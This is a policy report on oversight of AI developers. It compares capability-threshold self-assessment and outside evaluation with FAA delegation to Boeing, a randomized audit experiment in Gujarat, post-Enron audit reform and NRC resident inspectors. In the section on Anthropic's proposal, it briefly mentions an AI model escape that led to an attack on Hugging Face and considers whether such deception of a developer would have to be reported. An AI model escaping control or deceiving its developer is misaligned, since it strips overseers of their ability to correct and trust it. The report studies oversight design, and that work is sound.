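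In February 2024, an expert panel required by the 2020 law reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture. It also found staff who doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the delegates' unit, which reduced the opportunities to interfere with them. But the FAA's power to approve delegates does not give it control over their pay, and managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs.

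### How Boeing got its powers back

In August 2023 FAA officials tried to let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that the officials had no objective criteria, that problems on the 737 line were increasing, and that the case for the 787 rested on three inspections. Even if all three found no defect, the share of defective aircraft could have been as high as 63% (the 95% upper confidence limit).

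The second attempt was better designed because Boeing and the agency examined aircraft from the same lines in the same months. Under a plan the FAA (2025) announced that September, they issued certificates in alternate weeks, which freed inspectors to move to critical stages of assembly. The FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" over eight months and returned the task to Boeing in full from 20 July. That is better evidence than three inspections, but the announcement gave no counts, and Boeing's delegates knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors. The comparison also can't reveal defects that both groups miss, as happened with the missing bolts.

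The FAA has kept more of the design review for itself. When it approved the smaller MAX-7 in August 2026, after almost a decade of review, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and crew alerts (FAA, 2026).

### How AI developers judge their own thresholds

An AI developer's staff decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, much as Boeing's staff decided how to classify an MCAS failure. OpenAI's framework counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's leaders decide whether a model has reached that level, on the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity, according to its *Path to Astra*. Two days later,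 it began releasing Astra to selected customers but gave only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities.

The designation is good evidence that self-assessment can produce an unwelcome answer, because it brought restrictions on OpenAI's most valuable product. But OpenAI also decided that its safeguards were strong enough for release, and that was the decision with money at stake. The definition doesn't specify what counts as "many" or "well-defended", so two honest assessors could disagree about which model first crossed the threshold.

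Anthropic faced a similar ambiguity over weapons. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people who have basic training. In June 2026 its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, depending on what counts as novel and as significant help, which Anthropic decides.

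Anthropic's judgement on AI-driven research rested on even softer evidence. In the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, it reported that the model had saturated most of its automated tests, so they could no longer show that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. The staff know the work well, but they have a stake in the company, and 16 is few enough for managers to guess who gave an awkward answer. An auditor should ask how Anthropic chose them and whether anyone followed up on their answers before the final count.

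### Four conditions that AI developers mostly do not meet

Boeing's experience suggests that delegation needs a detailed standard written by someone other than the developer, a regulator able to check the work, protection for the delegate, and disclosure when the product changes. These conditions come mainly from one company's failures, so there is better evidence that delegation can fail without them than that it will work with them.

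The FAA had set failure rates per flight hour, so investigators could later show that Boeing had ranked MCAS wrongly. AI developers, by contrast, write their own thresholds. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that two of the main risks, loss of control and AI that speeds up AI research, have no accepted method of measurement. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) also warns that OpenAI wants the government to develop its methods jointly with the companies they will measure. The White House has a testing framework, but according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, only the participating companies know its details. ARI (2026), a policy group, says that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. An unpublished standard may still restrain a developer, but an outsider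 can't use it to show that the developer got a judgement wrong.

The second condition is partly met. Anthropic says it submits its models to the American and British government evaluators before release. But these tests are voluntary, and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the executive order of June 2026 rules out using its framework for mandatory licensing.

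Staff at AI developers who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold have less protection than Boeing's delegates now have. California's frontier AI law protects employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report those risks, but no regulator approves their appointment or penalises managers who pressure them. As a simple precaution, developers could record each person's judgement and reasons before the company's leaders meet, and show all of these records to the auditor.

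Disclosure is the condition that developers come closest to meeting. Anthropic keeps a dated public log of changes to its safety goals, which is more than Boeing disclosed about MCAS. Anthropic also judges its own work in the log, and in July 2026 it declared that its own policy proposal had fulfilled one goal, a roadmap for policymakers. Public logs of changes to rules don't cover changes to models. The equivalent of MCAS would be a model change, such as a new tool or a weaker refusal, that makes last month's assessment wrong.

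### Anthropic's aviation-style proposal

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes regulating AI the way the FAA regulates aviation. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release. Anthropic concedes in its accompanying *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) that "Self-assessment is not enough". The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. It lists four risks: biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse.

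Each developer would still assess its own models. Within six months of the law, it would also have to engage a qualified outside evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk report, question the company and publish a review. A government agency could then seek fines, block further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. The proposal also suggests ways to keep the agency from abusing these powers, such as requiring it to go to court.

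One of these options would weaken the agency considerably by letting it act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. The agency could intervene if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. If both honestly concluded that the risk was low, the agency could do nothing, even if its own staff disagreed. Under the same limit, the FAA could not have grounded an aircraft that Boeing's delegates and a competent outside inspector had both passed.

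The incident rules have a similar gap. Developers would report loss of control within 15 days only if it caused death or injury. An escape like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, would have to qualify for reporting on other grounds, such as deception of the developer that raised the risk of catastrophe. Aviation learns a great deal from incidents without injuries. The day before the first MAX crash, another crew had dealt with the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely.

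The news site gentic.news objects that the FAA certifies an aircraft's design, whereas Anthropic's plan would collect risk reports. That description is fair, but the FAA can certify a design because engineers know which properties make an aircraft safe. Without such a specification for AI models, a certificate would probably rest on test scores. Anthropic's plan is still stronger than the one OpenAI published eight days earlier. OpenAI's plan would require a government evaluation, but the evaluation could not stop a release, and developers could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline.

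### Who would do the checking

The obvious candidate in the United States is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is a unit of the Commerce Department that tests models before release. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026. In April the government dismissed the center's new director within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the center has had only an acting head since. In June the White House told the center to stop publishing its assessments while officials carried out the new executive order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, but the center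 kept testing models internally.

The November story concerned the centre's independence. Two former officials anonymously told the Associated Press (AP) that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This fits an October report, relayed by CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, that three senior officials would move there because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury findings. Others expect that working closer to the president will bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, which it needs. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions, and no public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding.

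The FAA's history partly supports the critics. The agency had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it until Congress removed the promotional role in 1996, and its managers still sided with Boeing against their own specialists two decades later. The current administration wants the United States to lead in AI, so an evaluator who reports to the White House could face the same conflict. Publication would be the best safeguard, because outsiders could compare the staff's findings with officials' decisions, but the centre has stopped publishing.

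Even a small centre could use a version of the FAA's alternating weeks. The developer and the centre could assess the same model separately, write down whether it has crossed each threshold, and only then exchange answers. Both would assess the same model instead of taking turns because AI models differ from one another much more than aircraft on one production line do. With half a dozen releases a year, the rate of agreement would mean little for some time, but each disagreement would immediately show which words in the threshold the two sides read differently.

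## Evidence on who should choose and pay the auditor

Boeing employed the people who certified its aircraft. Outside auditors are more independent than those employees were, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace them after a harsh report. Most companies in most industries choose and pay their own auditors, and AI developers are starting to do the same. The best evidence on whether this arrangement distorts what auditors report comes from a field experiment with polluting factories in India. Financial auditing has a long history of scandal and reform, but the evidence on which reforms worked is weaker.

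### How factories in Gujarat bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered yearly outside audits of factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hires an audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The safeguards look strict on paper. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm may audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files a false report can lose its certificate.

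Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these audits were close to worthless. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator distrusted the reports and barely read them. Factory owners then sued to abolish the scheme because the regulator did not follow up on the audits, but they lost.

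The researchers and the regulator tried a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use private audit firms. Most of the plants were textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report said. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and at the same points in the plant. If each plant had a 20% chance of a second visit, an auditor who invented readings at ten plants had an 89% chance that at least one of them would be revisited (1 − 0.8^10). In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The more accurate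 half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported 93% of the plants as within the legal limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the colleges found 59% over it.

| | Old rules | New rules |
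|---|---|---|
| Audits that put particulates just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Re-measurements in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "compliant" readings in audits over re-measurements, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore can't explain the drop in false reports.

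About six months after the last audits, the researchers found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.40). A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers have good reasons to think those readings were genuine, but the effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on auditors' honesty.

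The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, and in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%. Accurate reporting led to correction where a penalty was likely, which fits the experience of BP and Commonwealth Bank, where accurate findings went unresolved for years.

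### What the experiment leaves open

The researchers had too few plants to test each of the four changes separately, so nobody knows which of them produced the results. Two findings offer clues, though neither comes from a randomized comparison. Reported pollution jumped at the assigned plants just as the accuracy bonus began, and audit firms that had recently had a client re-measured also became more accurate at plants under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another, because an auditor can take a higher fee without doing more work unless its work is checked, and can still win business through a reputation for leniency unless auditors are assigned at random.

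The experiment lasted two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors. Regulators, auditors and factories also all agreed beforehand that the reports were unreliable. No one has shown that AI evaluators' reports are similarly unreliable, so reform may have less distortion to remove. Pollution also suits this approach unusually well, because a second team can sample the same chimney ten days later and compare both readings with the legal limit. The experiment and studies of random workplace inspections provide some of the strongest causal evidence available on audit design. The experiment's main lesson for AI is probably that the same auditor behaves differently when the client no longer chooses or pays them.

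### What changed after Enron

Enron, a Texan energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that it controlled. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist, objected to some of Enron's methods, and Andersen removed him from its Enron work after Enron complained. Andersen staff later shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost nearly all its business.

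Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and requires a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor. The audited company still pays the auditor. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that inspects audit firms and can fine them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

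The evidence for the ban on consulting is weaker than the scandal suggests. Before the law, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no link between consulting fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail.

Inspections have better support. The board's inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, read the files and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for the opinion. Because some foreign governments kept the inspectors out, Lamoreaux (2016) could compare auditors within their reach with auditors beyond it. Those within reach issued more warnings about failing clients and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, a difference that did not exist before inspections began. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) used the staggered start of inspections and found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings afterwards, presumably because they trusted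 the figures more. These are indirect signs of quality, since nobody re-audited the companies. Inspections also seem to burden small firms. DeFond and Lennox (2011) counted more than 600 small auditors that left the market after the law, though these tended to do poorer work.

Auditors can also game the inspections. KPMG, another of the largest firms, hired people from the oversight board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board's inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff then revised the files for those audits. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The visits in Gujarat probably worked partly because the auditors did not know where the colleges would go.

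### Why companies might still hire their own auditors

An auditor has to learn how a company works before she can find subtle problems, and a company that hires her willingly has reason to help her learn. An assigned auditor may spend most of the first visit getting access to the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues accept this point for financial audits, and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning the client's books takes a lot of work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, adds that outside assessors can confirm a company's safety claims and supply expertise it lacks. A developer that chooses its own evaluator will know which expertise it is missing, but it will also know which evaluators are lenient.

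Liability and reputation are supposed to counter that temptation. Investors can sue a financial auditor who approves false accounts, and an honest client gains nothing from the approval of a firm known for approving anything. Duflo and colleagues found some signs that accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat, and they think reputation should matter more in markets with a few large firms. Andersen was a large firm in such a market, and Enron's fees were under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. But the partners who ran the Enron account depended on that client much more than the firm did. In AI, a staff member who signs an assessment may have a similar personal stake in pleasing the developer if she hopes to work there next.

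Liability is weaker still. Many AI evaluators are small nonprofits with little money to lose in a lawsuit, and it is unclear who could sue them over a catastrophe their reports failed to predict.

### Who pays AI evaluators now

Some outside firms work for developers under commercial contracts, as the consultancy Accenture does for Anthropic. Others, such as METR, rely on donations. METR publishes a policy on conflicts of interest, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free computing credits. A developer can therefore put pressure on an evaluator it doesn't pay by giving it less access to the next model. NPR described the relationship as lopsided, with no uniform rules to protect the evaluators. Under the EU's code of practice, however, developers of the riskiest models are expected to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's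 *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

The Decoder reported that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for audits, raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. Its founder, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, sees these donors as insiders who want more accountability. He may well be right, but many of them probably also own shares in their employers. The British and American governments pay for their own testers, which replaces commercial pressure with political pressure. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that evaluators still lack a viable business model.

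Experience in financial auditing is also a reason to ask what else an evaluator does for the company. METR helps developers write their safety frameworks, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), and it has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Donations fund METR, so this is a milder problem than Andersen's consulting fees, but an adviser may be slow to notice flaws in a framework it helped write.

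These ties have not kept METR from criticising a developer in public. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on AI-driven research and judged that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem, in its view, was that a staff survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Few auditors in Gujarat under the old rules would have written such a critical review, though one example doesn't prove that other reviews were equally frank.

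### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a September 2026 Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a system much like the one in Gujarat. Congress would create a federal body to accredit and oversee private auditors and assign them to developers. Fees from developers that opt in would pay for the audits. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer this to testing by a federal agency because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of such agencies.

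| In Gujarat | In the proposal | The difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of auditor | The clearinghouse assigns the auditor | Few evaluators can test for a given danger, such as biological weapons |
| Fixed fee from a central fund | Fees from developers that opt in | A developer that expects a bad report can stay out |
| Unannounced re-measurement | Not among the four main recommendations, though oversight could include it | The model may have changed by the second visit |
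| Pay for accuracy | Also not among the four | Many judgements have no true value to compare with |

The opt-in fee is the weakest part of the clearinghouse proposal. The law required Gujarat's plants to file an audit or risk closure, yet about three in ten of those in the sample filed none in a typical year, for reasons ranging from ineligibility to protest against the scheme. A voluntary clearinghouse would probably attract the developers that need it least. It would also be a federal body, so the White House could put pressure on it, as critics fear it will on the government's AI testing centre. The clearinghouse would therefore need to assign auditors by a published lottery that officials can't adjust.

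Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests an industry-financed fund run by an independent manager, modeled on the existing AI Safety Fund. Developers would then not pay their assessors directly, and no new law would be needed, but the fund's rules would still have to define who is a qualified assessor. California's registry of auditors raises the same question. A forum post, *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, adds two conditions that would be easy to adopt: no evaluator should depend on a single funder, and developers should hold no seats on evaluators' boards.

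In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Merlin Stein and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in other industries and recommended dividing the work between public bodies and private firms. Public bodies would take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings, because the information is sensitive and the claims are expensive to verify. Private firms would audit governance and security under public oversight, since other industries already have markets for such audits. Public bodies might need hundreds of staff for their share. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* separately proposes a federally funded research centre that could compete with industry for such staff.

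Their division makes sense for expertise and secrecy, but the Gujarat evidence points to a problem. A second team can repeat a model test fairly easily, which gives a private tester some reason to be honest. Governance audits are much harder to repeat, so letting the company choose the auditor is worst there. If private firms do governance audits, public oversight has to include control over which firm audits which company.

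### The evaluators' own ties

An auditor who is assigned to a company and paid by a central body can still have friends and former colleagues at the company and hope to work there. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR, on these grounds. He argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that pay for evaluators, and that staff move among all three. Paying evaluators through a nonprofit doesn't necessarily remove the industry's influence. He made his chart of these connections with extensive help from AI and invites corrections, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single link.

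People involved in the forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1, its standard for independence, access and transparency, to which METR staff had contributed. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) answered that the standard has large gaps. One checklist question covers whether evaluation staff also work for the developer at the time, but not whether they left it last month or have a job offer from it. He cites a METR assessment of Anthropic in which the checklist correctly recorded "No" although one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. He took this from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist required.

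He also notes that the standard bars a developer from controlling its evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in the AI research company Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds a stake, AEF-1 would require its disclosure.

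Some of these gaps are easy to close. The journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant, and AEF-1 could adopt a similar period. Dependence on future access is harder to address, because any evaluator who wants to test the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Banning everyone with a past tie would exclude many of the people who understand these systems. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let experts with relevant ties discuss a guideline but not vote on the recommendations affected, and the same rule would work for AI assessments.

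METR's own policy sets a broader test than the checklist, which is whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would "have materially less trust" in the assessment if METR published the full details of the conflict. This test covers job talks and friendships, but METR's staff have to guess what a reasonable person would think. Bak-Coleman shows that the ties exist but not that they have changed a finding. Learning whether they have would require checking a sample of evaluators' work, as the colleges did in Gujarat.

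### Checking an AI auditor's work

A check on a model test could closely repeat the original. A second team would run the same tasks on the same version of the model, with the same tools and safeguards, and the developer would not know beforehand which tests the team had picked. The developer may replace the model within weeks, so it would have to keep the old version available. The teams would also need common methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which links government bodies from ten members including Britain, the United States and the EU, has written guidance for outside evaluators. UK AISI, the British member, expects shared practice to make results easier to compare.

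The number of tasks also matters. If the first team finds that a model completes 30 of 100 hacking tasks and the second finds 40 of 100, the gap is about 1.5 standard errors and could be due to chance. With 500 tasks each, the same success rates would be more than three standard errors apart. Gujarat's researchers could pool hundreds of plants to find a bias, but an AI evaluator may publish only a few assessments a year, so each re-measurement needs enough tasks to be informative on its own.

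A second team can't repeat a judgement about governance in this way, because by the time it arrives, managers have practised their answers and may have fixed whatever the first auditor noticed. It can still re-check the facts behind the judgement. If the first auditor wrote that staff had reviewed all 30 alarms in her sample, the second team can check the records for the same 30. The judgement itself is better reviewed as accounting inspectors do it, by reading the file and asking whether the evidence supports the opinion. Two readers could do this independently, as two teams might when rating a bank's board. Paying auditors for agreement would be a mistake, because the safest way to agree with an unknown colleague is to give the answer everyone expects.

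Another way to check auditors comes from economic theory. Duflo and colleagues cite a scheme in which whoever hires the inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An AI company's board could let a trusted outsider plant a harmless flaw in the records before an audit, such as a finding marked as closed with no evidence of a fix. An auditor who missed the flaw would have to explain why, and the board could detect the miss without having to agree on what good governance is.

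## Resident inspectors at nuclear plants and unannounced inspections

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and oversees American nuclear power plants, keeps at least two of its own inspectors at every operating plant all year, whereas auditors in Gujarat spent about a day per season at each factory. People who propose placing outside evaluators inside AI companies usually have these resident inspectors in mind. The NRC's approach has several parts besides resident inspectors, and the evidence is better for some parts than for others.

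### How the programme works

Inspectors used to travel to the plants from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time on site, according to *Is It Working*, a 1979 review. In June 1974 the government began a two-year trial in which two inspectors lived near reactors and together covered four sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved the idea in 1977 and dates the full programme to 1978, a year before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The NRC now has about 150 resident inspectors, some of them at fuel factories and construction sites.

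A federal rule reproduced by FindLaw gives resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they identify themselves and comply with security and radiation rules. The plant must also provide office space. Plant staff may not announce an inspector's arrival or presence to others on site unless the inspector asks them to.

NRC slides published by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority describe a resident inspector's typical morning. She visits the control room, where the operators tell her the state of the plant, then attends the daily planning meeting and reports to her regional office. She then decides what to inspect. She might watch a pump test, read the operators' logs, walk through a building, or check whether the plant has fixed an old problem. She also takes safety complaints from workers and works some evenings and weekends.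 The NRC publishes the residents' assessments every quarter.

Specialists from the regional offices cover subjects such as fire protection, security and radiation. In 2012 the NRC wrote in *Reactor Inspection Basics* that these specialists might make 10 to 25 routine inspections at each plant a year. Plants usually know the teams are coming because the teams ask for documents in advance.

An inspector who works beside the same people for years may start to see problems as they do. In an early paper on the programme, NRC staff acknowledged that a lone resident could lose objectivity. They limited the time an inspector could stay at one site and tightened the code of conduct, but considered a second resident the best protection. The limit was five years until the late 1990s. In 1997 NRC staff reported that it seemed to have helped keep residents objective, but they planned to try seven years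 because experience of a plant is also valuable. Seven years is now the maximum, though few residents come close to it. In 2012, according to NRC data, the average resident had been at their current site for three years.

The NRC pays the resident inspectors, but most of its money comes from the industry. Industry fees covered 87% of the roughly $800 million that the NRC spent on licensing and regulating commercial reactors in 2012, according to *Nuclear Power* (2013), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. As with the central fund in Gujarat, a plant can't withhold its fee from an inspector who reports a problem. However, the industry can still press for lower fees overall.

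### How the NRC grades a finding

The inspector first decides whether a problem is more than minor. The plant must correct minor problems too, but they normally don't appear in the inspection report. Anything more serious gets a colour. For equipment failures and similar problems, analysts use a model of the plant to estimate how much the problem raised the yearly chance of reactor core damage.

| Grade | Safety significance | Increase in yearly chance of core damage | What follows |
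|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Under 1 in 1,000,000 | The plant corrects the problem, and the NRC checks a sample of such corrections |
| White | Low to moderate | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection of the cause and the fix |
| Yellow | Substantial | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A broader extra inspection, including whether the problem exists elsewhere in the plant |
| Red | High | Over 1 in 10,000 | A wide examination of how the plant is run, and possibly legal orders |

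Suppose a broken backup pump raises the chance of core damage by 5 in 100,000 per year while it stays broken. If the plant takes 36 days to notice, about a tenth of a year, the increase is 5 in a million and the finding is White. If the plant notices in a week, the increase is just under one in a million and the finding is Green. Several White findings can together bring the same response as a Yellow one. Plants can dispute a grade, but both sides know beforehand what response each grade will bring. BP's auditors at Texas City had no such scale, and managers could accept a serious finding and still decide for themselves how much to do about it.

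### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Congress told the NRC in 2024 to become more efficient, and the president ordered it in May 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens. In July 2025 the agency directed inspectors to carry out only the minimum number of checks in each procedure. The staff's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (February 2026) then proposed a larger change. The table compares annual routine inspection hours at a typical site before these changes with the hours under the staff's proposal, which kept at least two residents at every plant.

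| Area | Before | Proposed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | −30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | −56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −36%* |
| Security | 287 | 149 | −48% |
| Follow-up of problems and events | 327 | 165 | −49% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | −38% |

*The NRC's percentage; the rounded hours give −38%.

The commissioners approved most of the plan on 25 March 2026. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records that they kept the regular team inspection of how plants correct their own problems, which the staff had proposed abolishing, but made it smaller and reduced it from every two years to every three. They cut engineering inspections, in which teams look for hidden design flaws, by more than the staff had proposed. These inspections had averaged 280 hours a year. The staff proposed 175 hours every year, and the commissioners chose 175 hours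 every three years, or about 58 a year. The staff had already warned that without large teams "some latent issues may be missed".

The NRC also raised the threshold for a Green finding, which now generally requires an actual effect on safety. A problem that might make equipment less reliable in future counts as minor. This should make grading more consistent, but it keeps the small departures that an auditor would use to spot a drift like NASA's out of the public record. Under a similar rule, NASA could have classed foam loss as minor when the foam came off the tank and hit nothing. At least one NRC official formally objected to the change, and the agency kept the objection confidential.

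In April the NRC's commissioners approved changes to the drills in which mock attackers test a plant's guards. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that plants will lead these drills by 2028 while the NRC observes. Cybersecurity inspections now happen every three years instead of every two, although the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) noted that the two rounds since 2022 had found hundreds of deficiencies.

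The NRC's case for the cuts is that plants have become safer. Events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60% over 25 years, and there were about half as many emergency shutdowns per year after 2020 as in the early 2000s. But routine inspection hours fell by only 7% over that period, from 2,165 to 2,012. The record is good evidence that plants improved under nearly the same amount of inspection, but weak evidence that they will stay as safe with much less of it.

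Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, argued in a video to staff that the security, radiation and emergency programmes "don't yield a lot of findings" (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*). A low count can mean that plants have few problems or that inspectors have looked less. Findings across the fleet fell to their lowest point in 2020, when the pandemic restricted inspections, and rose again afterwards. The staff recognised this weakness in the count and relied more on shutdowns and serious events than on Green findings.

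An NRC employee who spoke anonymously to Nilsen did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident, but thought inspectors would miss things. The agency is also losing experienced staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that Bradley Crowell, one of the commissioners, told a congressional hearing that interns and fellows would replace some of its most senior people. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in September questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its reforms. The commissioners have ordered an assessment of that combined effect, and the staff aim to finish their own review of the inspection changes by December 2028. If safety declines, the commissioners can restore some of the hours.

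### What residents find, and what they miss

The effect of resident inspectors on safety is unknown because nobody has tested it by removing them from a random set of plants. The NRC's data on findings offer some clues. Over ten years, inspectors recorded 972 findings under the procedure for checking how plants identify and correct problems. Twelve were White. The team that visited every two years found none of these, and residents and regional inspectors found them all during daily work and follow-up of selected issues.

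The NRC doesn't separate the residents' findings from those of the regional inspectors, or give the team's share of the 972. If the team made a quarter of all the findings, and its findings were as likely as the others to be serious, it would have missed all twelve serious ones by chance about 3% of the time (0.75^12). If it made a tenth, the chance would be 28%. The result therefore favours regular work at the plant over occasional visits, but how strongly depends on the team's share. Teams also do different work from residents, who are well placed to notice a valve in the wrong position, while an engineering team has time to check the calculation that determined the valve's size.

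Inspectors also differ in how many violations they detect. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, studied this using data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections. The number of violations recorded depends on both how many a plant has and how many the inspector notices, so his models accounted for undetected violations and for violations that persisted from one inspection to the next. He used the models to rank plants by their tendency to break the rules and to study how detection rates varied.

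Suppose one inspector reports an average of four violations per visit and another reports two. The second may have inspected plants with fewer violations, but if both inspected the same plants in similar periods, the second probably detects about half as many violations as the first. Even then, estimating how many violations both inspectors miss takes further assumptions or a more thorough check by someone else.

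Feinstein's data are from before the NRC introduced its colour grades in 2000, but the problem persisted. GAO found that between 2000 and 2012 the NRC region with the fewest reactors and the fewest inspection hours had the most low-level findings. The regions differed less on serious findings. The NRC later trained its inspectors to apply the threshold consistently, and the regions' numbers moved closer together, which suggests that part of the gap came from the inspectors rather than the plants.

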